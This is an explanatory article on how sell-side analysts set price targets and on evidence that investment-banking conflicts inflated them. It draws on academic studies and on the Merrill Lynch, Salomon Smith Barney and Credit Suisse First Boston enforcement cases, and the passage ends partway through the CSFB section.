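# Analyst price targets and investment-bank conflicts of interest: what the evidence shows

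## How price targets are made and who pays for them

A price target is the price that a stock analyst expects a company's share to reach, usually within 12 months. Sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokers, publish these targets for investors. The buy-side consists of the funds, insurers and other institutions that receive the research. They also employ analysts, whose work they generally keep private. Orcutt (2003), in *Investor Skepticism v. Investor Confidence*, describes a third group, independent analysts, who sell research and have no link to any bank or broker.

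Many sell-side analysts work for investment banks, which also earn fees from companies, chiefly by selling their new shares to investors. So when an analyst criticises a company, it may be one of the bank's customers, or one that the bank hopes to win. Mehran and Stulz (2006), in *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions*, define a conflict of interest as a situation in which one party to a transaction could gain directly by acting against the other. On that definition, the conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it, so evidence is needed to show how far it has pushed price targets up.

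### What a research report contains

An analyst's report usually contains a recommendation, an earnings forecast and a price target (Capizzi et al., 2022). The recommendation, or rating, is advice to buy, hold or sell, though some firms use their own terms, such as "overweight". The earnings forecast is an estimate of the company's profit per share over the next year or two. Dividing the price target by the current share price and subtracting one gives the implied return, so a $120 target on a $100 share implies a return of 20%, before dividends.

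Analysts normally use their earnings forecast to set the price target and the target to support the rating, but neither step is automatic. At JP Morgan, for instance, "overweight" meant that the analyst expected a share to beat the average of the others that the analyst covered. A share with an implied return of 10% could therefore be rated overweight if the industry's expected returns were low but not if they were high. The meaning of a target also varies a little. *Conflict or Credibility* (Spindler, 2004) describes it as the likely peak of the share price, which is easier to get right than the price on a particular day.

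### From an earnings forecast to a target

In the most common method, an analyst forecasts a company's annual earnings per share and multiplies the forecast by a price-earnings ratio, or P/E, that investors will plausibly pay (the "multiple"). The P/E is a share's price divided by the company's annual earnings per share.

*Expected EPS × Trailing P/E* (Ben-David and Chinco, 2024) examines how analysts said they set their price targets in 513 reports from 2003 to 2022. Some kind of multiple appeared in 94.5% of the reports, and a price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio appeared in 76.8%. The other multiples used measures such as sales, cash flow and book value, which help when a company has no profits. The sample leans towards very large companies, and a third of it consists of long reports by star analysts, so practice may differ for smaller companies.

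In December 2019 Chris Horvers of JP Morgan rated the retailer Home Depot "overweight" and set a target of $241 for December 2020. He forecast earnings of $11.50 a share for 2021, the year a buyer in December 2020 would be looking ahead to, and spent pages defending that forecast. To get the target, he multiplied it by 21.0, a backward-looking figure in line with the company's average P/E over three years.

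Ben-David and Chinco found that, to choose a multiple, analysts referred to the company's own past multiple in 63.5% of reports and to the multiples of similar companies in 74.1%, with about half of reports using both. Yin, Peasnell and Hunt (2016), in *How Do Sell-Side Analysts Obtain P/E Multiples to Value Firms?*, found that analysts then raise the multiple for expected growth and lower it for risk.

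All of this leaves analysts a lot of room for judgment. For example, a company that earned about $4.17 a share last year might have a share price of $100.

| Forecast earnings per share | Multiple | A reason for the multiple | Target | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 20 | Today's price divided by next year's forecast earnings | $100 | 0% |
| $5.00 | 24 | Today's price divided by last year's earnings | $120 | 20% |
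| $5.50 | 26 | The multiple of a faster-growing rival | $143 | 43% |

None of these assumptions is outlandish. The analyst with the $143 target expects 10% more profit than the one with the $120 target and uses a multiple two points higher. Together, those differences raise the target by 19% and more than double the implied return. A single high target is therefore very weak evidence of a bad motive, because the analyst can nearly always defend it.

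A study of earnings forecasts cannot settle whether price targets are inflated. If an analyst applies last year's multiple to next year's earnings, the implied return equals the forecast growth in earnings, which is 20% in the middle row ($5.00 over $4.17), and an inflated forecast raises the target in proportion. But an analyst can also leave the forecast alone and raise the multiple, which a study of forecasts alone would miss. CFA Institute's *Determinants of Analysts' Target P/E Multiples* (2015) summarises research on 321 reports that relied only on a P/E, and likewise concludes that the valuation depends on the multiple as well as the forecast.

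The main alternative to a multiple is a discounted cash flow model, in which the analyst forecasts the cash the company will produce each year and discounts later amounts, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. In the simplest version, a payment of *D* next year grows at a rate *g* for ever, the discount rate is *r*, and the share is worth *D* / (*r* − *g*). With a payment of $5.00, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 4%, the share is worth $100. With growth of 5%, it is worth $125. The method has more theory behind it than a multiple, but it leaves the analyst almost as much room for judgment because nobody can observe the perpetual growth rate.

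Ben-David and Chinco found that 30.2% of reports mentioned a discount model, but only 5.5% relied on one alone. Analysts tend to use these models when multiples don't work, as with a biotechnology company that has no profits, or in particular industries such as shipping and mining. Some analysts blend methods, which gives them more choices to make with each technique they add. In 2019, for example, Mike Mayo of Wells Fargo valued Citigroup at the simple average of six techniques.

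Since 2002, US rules have required analysts to explain how they reached a target, which made this research possible. The explanation shows the calculation but not the order in which the analyst did it. An analyst who started with a $143 target and then found a multiple to justify it would publish the same explanation as one who started with the multiple of 26.

### Why companies want coverage from the bank they hire

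An underwriter is a bank that a company pays to sell its new shares or bonds to investors. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and a seasoned offering is a later sale of new shares. A mandate is a company's appointment of a bank to run either kind of offering.

A company going public is usually little known, and its managers expect its shares to sell for more once big investors have heard of it, which many do through research coverage. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), cite surveys of chief executives and finance chiefs who took companies public in the 1990s. About 75% named the research department's quality and the analyst's reputation as key factors in choosing the lead underwriter. In *Conflicts of Interest Faced by Brokerage Firms and Their Research Analysts*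 (2001), Unger, then acting chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress that its staff had examined 317 initial public offerings and found that the underwriter also provided research coverage in 308 of them.

Even a sober report makes a company known, but managers have reasons to prefer praise. Ronald Glantz had worked in the business for 32 years, some of them as research director at the broker Paine Webber, when he testified to the same House subcommittee in 2001 (*Oral Testimony of Ronald Glantz*). He said a higher share price lets a company raise the same money by issuing fewer shares, makes it harder to take over, and increases what its executives make from their stock options.

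An affiliated analyst works for a bank that underwrites, or recently underwrote, the company's securities. The analyst has an incentive to rate the company favorably, but may also know more about it than rivals do, having helped the bank investigate it before the offering. Michaely and Womack treat this superior information as a serious alternative to bias in explaining favorable ratings. If it is the explanation, affiliated analysts' advice should turn out better than other analysts'.

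Under this definition, an analyst whose bank is still hoping for a mandate counts as unaffiliated. If the hope of business raises ratings as much as business already won, comparing the two groups will understate the effect of banking.

After an IPO, the underwriters' analysts must wait for a quiet period to end before they can publish research on the company. The period lasted 25 calendar days for the early 1990s IPOs that Michaely and Womack studied, and regulators have changed it since. Other analysts were technically free to comment during those days but typically did not, so researchers can compare affiliated and unaffiliated analysts from the same starting date.

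### Who pays for the research

Investors have seldom paid for research separately. They have mostly paid for it through trading commissions, the fees that brokers charge for buying and selling shares. In the United States, this practice grew out of the minimum commissions that the New York Stock Exchange set until 1 May 1975. The charge per share was the same on an order of 100 shares as on one of 100,000, according to Zweig's *The Day Wall Street Changed Forever*. Large investors were paying far too much, and brokers, who could not cut their prices, competed for their business by offering research.

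In 1975 the SEC abolished fixed commissions. In a checklist sent that February, preserved in the SEC Historical Society's *In the Midst of Revolution*, it asked brokers whether they planned "to charge hard dollars for research", meaning a separate cash price. Most did not. Congress passed Section 28(e) that year, which lets a fund manager use clients' money to pay more than the cheapest commission if the research is worth the difference. Brokers therefore kept bundling research with commissions, but earned much less from it. By Glantz's account, the average commission had been over 40 cents a share when he started in the business, and institutions were soon paying less than 6 cents.

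Laird, the top-rated research firm of Glantz's early career, failed within five years, as did most of its peers. Glantz recalled that research moved first to brokers with many individual customers, who were still paying the old rates, and then, from the mid-1980s, to the big investment banks. The attraction by then was underwriting revenue. Trading $300 million of a company's stock for institutions brought in $300,000, of which less than $25,000 reached the research department. Underwriting a new issue of about the same size brought in at least $10 million, more than 33 times the commission.

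At the hearing recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Analyzing the Analysts* (2001), Paul Kanjorski, a member of Congress, said that after deregulation in 1975, Wall Street firms began using investment banking to pay for their research departments. Later writers repeat the point, sometimes without new evidence. Spindler, for example, dates the conflict to 1975 and cites this hearing. The account is plausible, and people who lived through the period describe it in similar terms, but it is based on recollection, not on the banks' financial accounts. The funding gap that banking money filled is harder to dispute. According to *Promises, Promises*, an article in the trade magazine Institutional Investor, no investor since 1975 has been willing to pay enough to make research profitable on its own.

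Europe has tried direct payment through its MiFID II rules, which generally required fund managers to buy research separately from trading, either with their own money or through an explicit charge to clients. Many of those affected were disappointed with the results. *UK Investment Research Review* (Kent, 2023) recommended giving managers more choice in how they pay. In a June 2024 speech, *Investment Research, Revisited*, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda cited the review's finding that separate payment had hurt the quality and coverage of research on UK companies, and argued for looser rules in the United States as well.

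Brokers that depend on trading commissions also have a reason to favor good news. Mehran and Stulz point out that anyone with cash can act on an upgrade, whereas a downgrade mostly interests people who already own the share, at least when short selling is expensive. Some analyst optimism would therefore probably remain even without underwriting.

### Bias and inaccuracy

Bias is the tendency of price targets to err in one direction, while inaccuracy is the size of their errors in either direction.

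Suppose one analyst sets four targets that each turn out 10% too high, and another sets four that turn out 30% too high, 30% too low, 20% too high and 20% too low. The first analyst has a bias of 10% and an average miss of 10%. The second has no bias but an average miss of 25%. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, or scatter, of the errors, which is 100 + 0 for the first analyst and 0 + 650 for the second. An investor who knows the first analyst's bias can correct for it by marking the targets down, but can't do the same for the second analyst, whose errors have no consistent direction.

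Measuring bias in price targets requires many targets set over several years. When the whole market falls by 30%, nearly every target set the year before looks too high, including those from unbiased analysts. A bias that all analysts share is also weak evidence that underwriting influences targets. The relevant evidence is the difference between targets from affiliated analysts and those from other analysts covering the same companies at the same time.

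Michaely and Womack report a 1995 study by Dugar and Nathan in which analysts at a company's investment bank were more optimistic about the company than other analysts were, but their earnings forecasts were just as accurate on average. This can happen because a small bias adds little to the average error. For example, if errors follow a bell curve centered on zero and average 25% in size, adding an optimistic bias of three percentage points raises the average error to only about 25.1%.

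## Why an analyst might publish an optimistic view: theory, pay and careers

Price targets can be too high for reasons unrelated to underwriting. An analyst might want readers to trade, want to keep access to the company's managers, or believe the company's story. These explanations differ in whether they predict that affiliated analysts, whose banks underwrite the company's securities, will be more optimistic than other analysts.

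### Business, knowledge and belief

Banks are suspected of pressing their analysts to write favorably about clients and potential clients. If analysts give in, affiliated analysts should be more optimistic than others covering the same company, and their advice should turn out worse.

Reputation gives analysts a reason to limit their optimism, since an analyst who misleads fund managers can lose their business. *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates* (Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, 2003) examined analysts' recommendations ahead of US share sales between 1993 and 2002. The better-regarded analysts and banks tended to be less aggressively optimistic, which is consistent with their having more to lose.

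If affiliated analysts instead have better information than other analysts, their advice should turn out better. Michaely and Womack add that the share price should then react more strongly to affiliated analysts' recommendations than to anyone else's.

Trading commissions are another possible motive. *Finding diamonds in the rough*, a study of which loss-making companies analysts choose to follow, cites Hayes (1998) for the point that unfavorable forecasts limit commissions. Jackson (2005), in *Trade Generation, Reputation, and Sell-Side Analysts*, found that optimistic analysts and analysts with high reputations both brought their brokers more trade, and that accurate analysts earned higher reputations. An analyst who exaggerates therefore gains orders now but risks losing some later if their reputation suffers. Jackson showed that optimism can persist despite this trade-off, even without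 banking ties.

Finally, analysts can be honestly wrong. Someone who has followed a company for years may come to believe in it. Even if this affects all analysts equally, affiliated analysts can end up more optimistic than unaffiliated ones without any pressure, because companies choose their banks. Suppose that analysts at five banks hold honest views of a company's prospects, which average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the company hires the bank whose analyst is most optimistic. On average, that analyst's view will be 11.6 points above zero and the other four will be 2.9 points below, a gap of 14.5 points. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether an analyst's view changed once business was at stake, or whether optimism wins mandates at all.

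### Optimism in exchange for access

Managers know things about their company that outsiders don't, and they can choose whose questions to answer. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, modeled analysts who make somewhat optimistic forecasts to get better access to managers. In the model, even an analyst who cares only about accuracy publishes forecasts that are too high.

Suppose that the variance of the errors is 100 for an unbiased forecast, and that each point of optimism, *b*, buys enough information from managers to reduce the variance by 4. With the square of the bias added, the average squared error is

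*b*² + 100 − 4*b*.

The result is 100 with no bias, 97 with one point of bias, 96 with two, 97 with three and 100 with four. The slope, 2*b* − 4, is zero when *b* = 2, so this analyst's most accurate forecast is 2 points too high.

If each point of optimism reduced the variance by *k*, the best bias would be *k*/2. Optimism should therefore be greatest where managers' information is most useful, such as at companies with little other public information. Lim's model likewise implies that bias will vary predictably with the analyst and the company, and individual analysts' forecasts were consistent with this.

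Readers don't necessarily lose from this. Even someone who takes the forecast at face value gets a slightly more accurate number than an unbiased analyst without the access could have offered. In this example, the typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error, falls only from 10 points to 9.8. A reader who knows about the bias can subtract the 2 points, which cuts the average squared error to 92, but the typical error still falls only to about 9.6.

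*Analysts' Rationality and Forecast Bias* (Mest and Plummer, 2003) tested the idea by comparing analysts' sales forecasts with their earnings forecasts. If analysts use optimism to please managers, they should be less optimistic about figures that managers care less about. Neither this study nor Lim's examined price targets. Managers who own stock options presumably care about price targets at least as much as earnings forecasts, but this is a guess.

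Analysts also value access to company managers because their clients want it. An analyst whom managers shut out can offer clients fewer meetings with the company. At some firms, as much as one-third of an analyst's yearly pay can depend on arranging such meetings, according to James Valentine, the founder of a training firm for analysts, who is cited in ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Analysts Give Investors What They Want* (2017).

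### What analysts leave unpublished

An analyst who dislikes a company can often just not cover it. Suppose again that honest views average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that analysts never publish a view below −5. If the views follow a bell curve, about 31% of them go unpublished, and the rest average

10 × 0.352 / 0.691 = 5.1 points,

where 0.352 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off and 0.691 is the share of views that analysts publish. Published opinion is about 5 points above the average of all opinion, and nobody has lied.

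Published views can be high on average and still be accurate. If every view were exactly right, the high average would only mean that analysts had picked good companies. The bias comes from errors, because an analyst is more likely to publish when an error favors the company. If half of the variance in views comes from real differences between companies and half from error, then half of the 5.1 points is also error, and published views would be about 2.5 points too high.

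McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, looked for this behavior among 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who covered 3,774 companies. They found that analysts add companies when their information is favorable and drop them when it is unfavorable, as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997) reports. These choices were informative, since return on equity, a measure of profitability, was higher at companies analysts had just added than at those they already covered. It was lower at companies they dropped, and lower still at companies none of them covered.

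McNichols and O'Brien also found that analysts were slow to deliver bad news. The median gap was 127 days between downgrades and 98 days between upgrades. This delay looks less like innocent selection. McNichols suggested several motives for favoring good news, including trading commissions and the hope of banking business. Banking pressure could therefore lead analysts to withhold bad news even if they believed everything they published.

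Later research on coverage often relies on an unreliable measure of when coverage begins. Researchers usually date it from the first recommendation that a standard database records for an analyst or broker. Jung, Yu and Zhao (2023), in *Identification of analyst coverage initiations*, checked this against a large set of reports in which analysts announced that they were starting coverage. The usual methods counted many false initiations and missed many real ones.

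A company expects coverage from its underwriter, so the underwriter's analyst can't easily stay silent. In the example above, an analyst who had to publish every view would average zero, while the others averaged 5.1. Selective coverage alone would therefore make affiliated analysts look more cautious than other analysts, unless their banks turned away companies that the analysts disliked.

| Explanation | Affiliated analysts compared with others | Other signs |
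|---|---|---|
| Banking pressure | More optimistic | Their advice turns out worse, and their optimism rises when a mandate is at stake |
| Superior information | Not necessarily more optimistic | Their advice turns out better |
| Trading commissions | About the same | Analysts at brokers with no banking business are optimistic too |
| Access to management | About the same, or less optimistic if they already have access | Optimism is greatest where managers' information is worth most |
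| Selective coverage | Less optimistic, if they have to cover clients | Analysts add companies on good news and drop them on bad |
| Honest over-optimism | About the same, unless companies hire the bank that likes them most | Optimism doesn't depend on how analysts earn their pay |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and one can mask the effect of another. An affiliated analyst who has better information but also feels pressure to be optimistic might give advice that performs about as well as other analysts' advice.

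### Why good news loses credibility

Investors who know that some analysts have a reason to exaggerate will discount what they read. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied what happens when investors can't tell which analysts have such a reason.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and every analyst knows the true value. Five analysts in eight are honest and want investors to price the share correctly. The other three want the price to be as high as possible. If investors believed exact figures, these three would always announce $100. Investors would then stop believing any analyst who announced $100, so honest analysts could no longer convince them when the share really was worth that much.

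A cruder system with only two ratings can still work. Analysts who want a high price always publish a "buy". Honest analysts publish whichever rating will bring the price closer to the share's true value, so they publish a "sell" if the share is worth less than $40 and a "buy" if it is worth more. Only honest analysts publish a sell, so investors respond to it by pricing the share at $20, halfway between $0 and $40. Half of all buys come from honest analysts, and the shares in those cases are worth $70 on average. The other half come from analysts who always publish a buy, and those shares are worth $50 on average. Investors therefore respond to a buy by pricing the share at $60. A share worth exactly $40 is equally far from $20 and $60, so honest analysts have no reason to change the cutoff.

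An honest analyst who finds that a share is worth $95 can raise its price only to $60 with a "buy" rating. Adding a "strong buy" rating wouldn't help, because every analyst who wanted a high price would switch to it, and investors would discount it too. Investors would believe a "strong sell", since no analyst who wanted a high price would publish one.

Morgan and Stocken reached the same conclusions more generally. Any uncertainty about analysts' incentives prevents them from conveying everything they know. Analysts end up using broad categories such as buy and sell even when no one requires them to. Honest analysts can convey bad news credibly under certain conditions, but never good news. A price target is much more finely graded than a three-level rating, but by this logic the extra detail in a very high target is worth little to a careful reader.

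Investors in the example price shares correctly on average. They value a quarter of them at $20 and three-quarters at $60, which averages $50, but they lose the ability to tell a good share from an excellent one. Biased advice can make investors overpay systematically only if some of them take it more literally than these investors do.

Analysts who exaggerate may also do less research. Meng's doctoral thesis, *Analyst Reputation, Communication and Information Acquisition* (2012), describes an equilibrium in which only analysts whose interests match those of investors acquire information, since an analyst who intends to publish good news regardless gains little from it.

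### Which analysts get the better jobs

Outsiders rarely see what banks pay their analysts, so Hong and Kubik (2003) tracked analysts' job moves in *Analyzing the Analysts: Career Concerns and Biased Earnings Forecasts*. Their data contained the earnings forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They classed about ten houses as high-status each year, using a poll in which fund managers vote for the best analysts, known as All-Americans or All-Stars. They treated a move from another house to a high-status one as a promotion, and the reverse as a demotion.

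They scored an analyst's optimism by how often over three years the analyst's forecasts were above the average of other analysts' forecasts for the same company. They ranked accuracy against the same rivals. They adjusted for accuracy, experience, employer, year, and the number of companies covered when testing the effect of optimism.

Optimistic analysts had better career outcomes. In a typical year, 2.7% of experienced analysts at lower-status houses were promoted. The most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to be promoted, which puts their chance at a little over 5%. At high-status houses, 7.8% of analysts were demoted each year, and the most optimistic tenth were 38% less likely to be demoted. Accuracy also helped. The most accurate tenth were 41% more likely to be promoted, and the least accurate tenth were 62% more likely to be demoted. Unusually pessimistic analysts faced no clear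 penalty.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from banking. On average, only about 3% of the stocks an analyst covered were recent IPOs led by the analyst's own firm. For analysts with no such stocks, being among the least accurate tenth raised the yearly chance of demotion by about six percentage points. When the share of these stocks was five percentage points higher, that increase was about two points smaller, and optimism lowered the chance of demotion by about three points more. Banking pressure would produce this pattern, but both results are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard.

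The promotions went to analysts at lower-status firms, few of which did much underwriting, so Hong and Kubik inferred that the industry rewards analysts for promoting stocks in general. Promoting stocks would help brokers earn commissions as well as help banks win mandates.

Inaccuracy hurt analysts' careers less during the stock market boom. Ranking in the least accurate tenth of analysts raised the chance of demotion by 8.1 percentage points between 1986 and 1995, but by only 4.6 points between 1996 and 2000. The reward for optimism appeared to grow during the boom, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

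Because the study wasn't an experiment, it can't establish that optimism itself led to better jobs. Analysts who are persuasive and good with clients might be both more optimistic and more employable. The optimism score also treats a forecast one cent above the average the same as one a dollar above it, so the study can't show how much an analyst must exaggerate to advance. It measured earnings forecasts, so it provides no direct evidence that high price targets help anyone's career.

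### What banks pay for

*What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses a leading Wall Street bank's pay records from 1988 to 2005, which are much rarer data. In 2005 dollars, the bank's median analyst earned $397,675 in 1994, $1,148,435 in 2001 and $647,500 in 2005. Bonuses accounted for nearly all of the change. They made up 46% of total pay in 1990 and 84% in 2002.

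Groysberg and colleagues ran their main tests on 401 yearly pay records from 1994 to 2005. They first compared analysts with each other, then looked at how each analyst's pay changed from year to year. The second comparison removes the effect of lasting differences in talent.

| Factor | Difference in pay between analysts | Change in the same analyst's pay |
|---|---|---|
| All-Star status in the fund managers' poll | 61% | 16% |
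| A place on the Wall Street Journal's list of top stock-pickers | 23% | 11% |
| Each $1 million of underwriting fees from companies the analyst covers | 7% | 6% |
| Accuracy of earnings forecasts | None detected | None detected |

The underwriting effect is almost the same in both comparisons, so it doesn't arise only because the bank assigns its most able analysts to the companies that sell the most shares. The effect is also large enough that, if the relationship held for bigger sums, $10 million in fees would roughly double an analyst's pay. This is broadly in line with Michaely and Womack's account of the 1990s, in which analysts who helped with underwriting could receive bonuses two to four times those of other analysts.

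The bank rewarded analysts for fees, but the pay study had no measure of how favorable their reports were, so it doesn't establish that the bank also rewarded optimism. Linking these figures to inflated price targets also requires evidence that analysts believed favorable reports brought in the fees. Some of the emails that regulators later collected are relevant to that question.

Investors also strongly influenced analysts' pay. All-Star status raised an analyst's pay by about as much as $7 million in underwriting fees did. This effect disappeared once Groysberg and colleagues controlled for the fund managers' votes behind the ranking, which closely track the votes investors use to divide commissions among brokers. Analysts at this bank therefore had to please professional investors who read their research, as well as the investment-banking side.

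Analysts could please those readers without accurate forecasts. In 2005 the bank's evaluation booklet recorded clients' opinions, meetings with clients (an average of 140 per analyst), the number of reports, and the returns on buy recommendations. It left out the accuracy of earnings forecasts, and none of the measures that Groysberg and colleagues list concerned price targets. The research director told them that an analyst whom clients pay for is a good one "whether or not they get the earnings, or for that matter, stock prices, right". Accuracy worked more like a minimum standard than a way to earn a bonus, since analysts with very large forecast errors were more likely to leave for a lower-status bank or drop out of the data.

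Data from a second high-status bank gave similar results, and research directors at other leading banks described similar practices. Groysberg and colleagues warn against applying the findings to smaller brokers that have few star analysts and little underwriting.

Reforms in the early 2000s barred investment bankers from evaluating analysts or helping to set their pay. According to a Cato Institute article, these restrictions caused a large drop in bonuses. At one big bank, for example, the median fell from $940,007 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005. Groysberg and colleagues report the same figures but are more cautious about the cause. Pay at the bank they studied rose and fell with market activity throughout the period, and market activity also declined in those years.

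Brown, Call, Clement and Sharp surveyed several hundred analysts after the reforms, and interviewed 18 in depth, for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015). According to a summary from Temple University's Fox School of Business, accurate earnings forecasts and profitable recommendations had relatively little direct effect on analysts' pay. Private conversations with managers remained essential to their work, and Lim's explanation depends on this. In the survey, 44% of analysts called success at generating "underwriting business or trading commissions" very important to their pay. Because the question combined the two, we can't tell from the answers how much of the incentive still came from banking. Analysts also had a reason to understate banking's role, since the rules no longer allowed firms to pay them for winning banking business.

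## What internal emails and enforcement cases revealed

In the early 1990s, US brokerage analysts issued about six buy recommendations for every sell. By 2000 the ratio was 100 to one. Paul Kanjorski cited these figures, from the data firm First Call, when a House subcommittee opened hearings on analysts in June 2001. Fewer than 1% of 28,000 recommendations from late 1999 and most of 2000 were to sell, according to the House Financial Services Committee transcript. Technology shares fell steeply during the same period.

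Banking pressure was only one possible explanation for the shortage of sell ratings. To test it, investigators needed to know what analysts believed when they published.

At a second hearing in July, Unger described what SEC staff had found at nine firms that underwrote many IPOs. At seven of them, investment bankers had a say in analysts' bonuses. Sixteen of the 57 analysts the staff reviewed had bought shares in a company before its IPO, then started covering it with a buy rating. Three of them made between $100,000 and $3.5 million by selling shares they were still telling investors to buy. None of the nine firms reported that bankers had the authority to stop a downgrade.

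### Merrill Lynch and Henry Blodget

Henry Blodget led Merrill Lynch's research on Internet companies from 1999 to 2001. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, subpoenaed the emails of Blodget's team, and Merrill sent 30 large boxes (Time's *Eliot Spitzer*). On 8 April 2002 Spitzer won a court order requiring Merrill to reform its ratings, though Merrill said a judge had put the order on hold for 72 hours (CNN/Money's *Merrill ordered to reform ratings* (2002)). The affidavit behind the order alleged that many ratings "did not reflect the analysts' true opinions" (quoted in Moss Gilmore Law's *Rise and Fall of a Rock Star*). Merrill replied that Spitzer had taken a few emails out of context.

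The SEC's *Complaint* against Blodget, filed a year later, sets the emails beside the published ratings. Merrill gave each share two ratings from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), one for the next 12 months and one for the longer term. A 1 meant an expected gain of more than 20%, and a 3 meant anything from a 10% loss to a 10% gain. Blodget never gave an Internet share a 4 or a 5. In September 2000 a junior analyst told a banking client that the scale ran from 1 to 5, "but we don't cover anything below a 3".

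GoTo.com, which sold advertising in Internet search results, hired Merrill in 2000 to raise money for its European subsidiary, and Merrill prepared to start covering the company. In November Blodget asked the junior analyst for an honest view of the stock. The analyst saw no reason to own it, thought it could fall further, and said that without banking the rating would be 3-2. Merrill's research managers also favored 3-2. A banker wrote that the plan had been to publish a 3-1 once the stock reached $10, and that nobody wanted to see a 3-2. The stock passed $10 the following week, and Blodget published a 3-1 on 11 January 2001. That day a fund client asked him what was interesting about GoTo except banking fees, and he replied "nothin".

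In April Blodget upgraded GoTo to 2-1 and set a target of $18 to $19, when the stock was at $11.57. By 4 May the stock had reached $21.92, and he privately told a client that it was "overdone". Merrill still recommended the stock in reports on 22 and 23 May. On 25 May GoTo told a Merrill banker that it was leaning towards another underwriter for its next share sale. A few hours later an analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade, and his delighted reply included an obscenity. He published the downgrade on 6 June, the morning GoTo named underwriters that did not include Merrill.

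The downgrade cited GoTo's high share price, but the price had barely moved since Merrill's recommendations in May. The prospect of banking business had changed, which makes this sequence stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than any single rude email. It is poor evidence that Merrill's research was inaccurate, though, because the published view turned out better than the private one. GoTo's share price more than doubled between January and late May, and it passed its 12-month target in nine days.

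Shares of InfoSpace, an Internet services company, fell from $140 in January 2000 to $8.59 a year later, and Merrill kept its 1-1 rating on the stock until December 2000. In July, Go2Net hired Merrill to advise on its sale to InfoSpace. Blodget repeated the 1-1 rating the next day, and two days after that he called the stock "a powder keg" in an email. A colleague answered that he still believed in the company's long-term prospects, but that a harsher report would have "angered everyone".

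By October InfoSpace was trading at around $20, but Merrill's price target was still $100. Blodget asked the analyst who had taken over the coverage to reset the "stupid price target" and called the stock a "piece of junk". The SEC quoted no email in which a banker asked for the $100 target. It may have been left over from when the stock traded above $100.

Merrill also used coverage to seek new clients. Blodget listed his team's work on LifeMinders, an online marketing company that Merrill was courting, as "coverage for future banking". He began coverage in September 2000 with a 2-1 rating, when the shares were at $22.69. In December, when they were at $4, he privately called the company worthless, in coarser terms, and blamed himself for giving it the benefit of the doubt. He then repeated the 2-1 rating. His regret suggests that he had once believed in LifeMinders. Because the company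 was not yet a client, he would have counted as an unaffiliated analyst.

Blodget estimated that his team had helped with deals worth about $115 million to Merrill in the year to November 2000. In April 2003 he agreed to pay $4 million and accept a permanent ban from the securities industry. Merrill settled for $200 million, including $100 million in penalties it had already paid to the states. Neither Blodget nor Merrill admitted or denied the allegations, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003). The agreements were part of the Global Settlement, in which twelve investment banks settled with US regulators in 2003 and 2004.

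### Salomon Smith Barney and Jack Grubman

Jack Grubman covered telecom companies for Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. From 1999 to 2001 the bank earned more than $790 million in fees from companies he covered and paid him over $48 million, according to the SEC's *Complaint* against him.

Grubman had rated AT&T neutral since 1995. Sanford Weill, Citigroup's co-chief executive, sat on AT&T's board, and AT&T's chief executive sat on Citigroup's. After AT&T complained about Grubman's remarks, Weill asked him to take a "fresh look" at the company. In October 1999 AT&T's board began discussing the sale of a tracking stock in its wireless business, a share whose value follows that part of the company. On 5 November Grubman sent Weill a memo in which he described his progress on AT&T and asked for help getting his children into a selective preschool. On 29 November he raised AT&T from neutral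 to buy. The board approved the share sale six days later.

AT&T chose its underwriters by scoring the competing banks, with 55% of the score based on its opinion of their telecom analysts. Grubman got the highest possible score, partly because he rated AT&T a "strong buy." Salomon became one of three lead banks and earned $63 million from the sale in April 2000. Three weeks later, Grubman cut his AT&T target from $75 to $65, and by late October his rating was back at neutral. AT&T's scoring is direct evidence that favorable research brought in fees in this case, which pay records alone could not show.

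Grubman's motive is harder to establish. In January 2001 he told a friend by email that he had upgraded AT&T to get his children into the preschool, not to win the wireless business. He said Weill had needed the vote of AT&T's chief executive in a struggle for control of Citigroup. Grubman made this boast more than a year after the upgrade, so it may not be reliable. But Weill did call a member of the preschool's board, and Citigroup later pledged $1 million to the institution that ran it. The Los Angeles Times' *Analyst Was Asked to Reevaluate AT&T* reported that Weill acknowledged asking for the fresh look but denied seeking an upgrade to win favor with AT&T.

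The evidence of pressure from bankers is clearer for 2001. Winstar, a telecom company that Grubman had recommended, filed for bankruptcy on 18 April. Grubman told colleagues that six similar companies "must not remain buys". Salomon's head of investment banking then told him by phone that downgrades would anger the companies and hurt the bank's business. Grubman lowered his price targets instead and kept the buy ratings for two to six and a half months. In June he reminded the head of US research that he had wanted to downgrade the companies "but got huge pushback from banking".

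In September 2002 NASD, the brokers' self-regulator, fined Salomon $5 million over its Winstar research, according to CNN/Money's *NASD fines Salomon $5M* (2002). In April 2003 the SEC (2003) and other regulators announced that Grubman would pay $15 million and leave the industry permanently. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to a copy of the announcement at Mondo Visione. His agreement with NASD also barred him from publicly denying its allegations, so we can infer little from his silence afterwards.

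### Credit Suisse First Boston

Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB) wrote the incentive into some analysts' contracts. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against the bank, analysts outside its technology group could receive up to 3% of the net revenue from a banking deal, capped at $250,000. In the technology group, half of banking revenue after certain expenses went into the bonus pool. Frank Quattrone, the banker who ran the group, decided the final bonuses with two other department heads. Because a pay formula covered a whole group of analysts, it is better evidence than an email of how common the incentive was.

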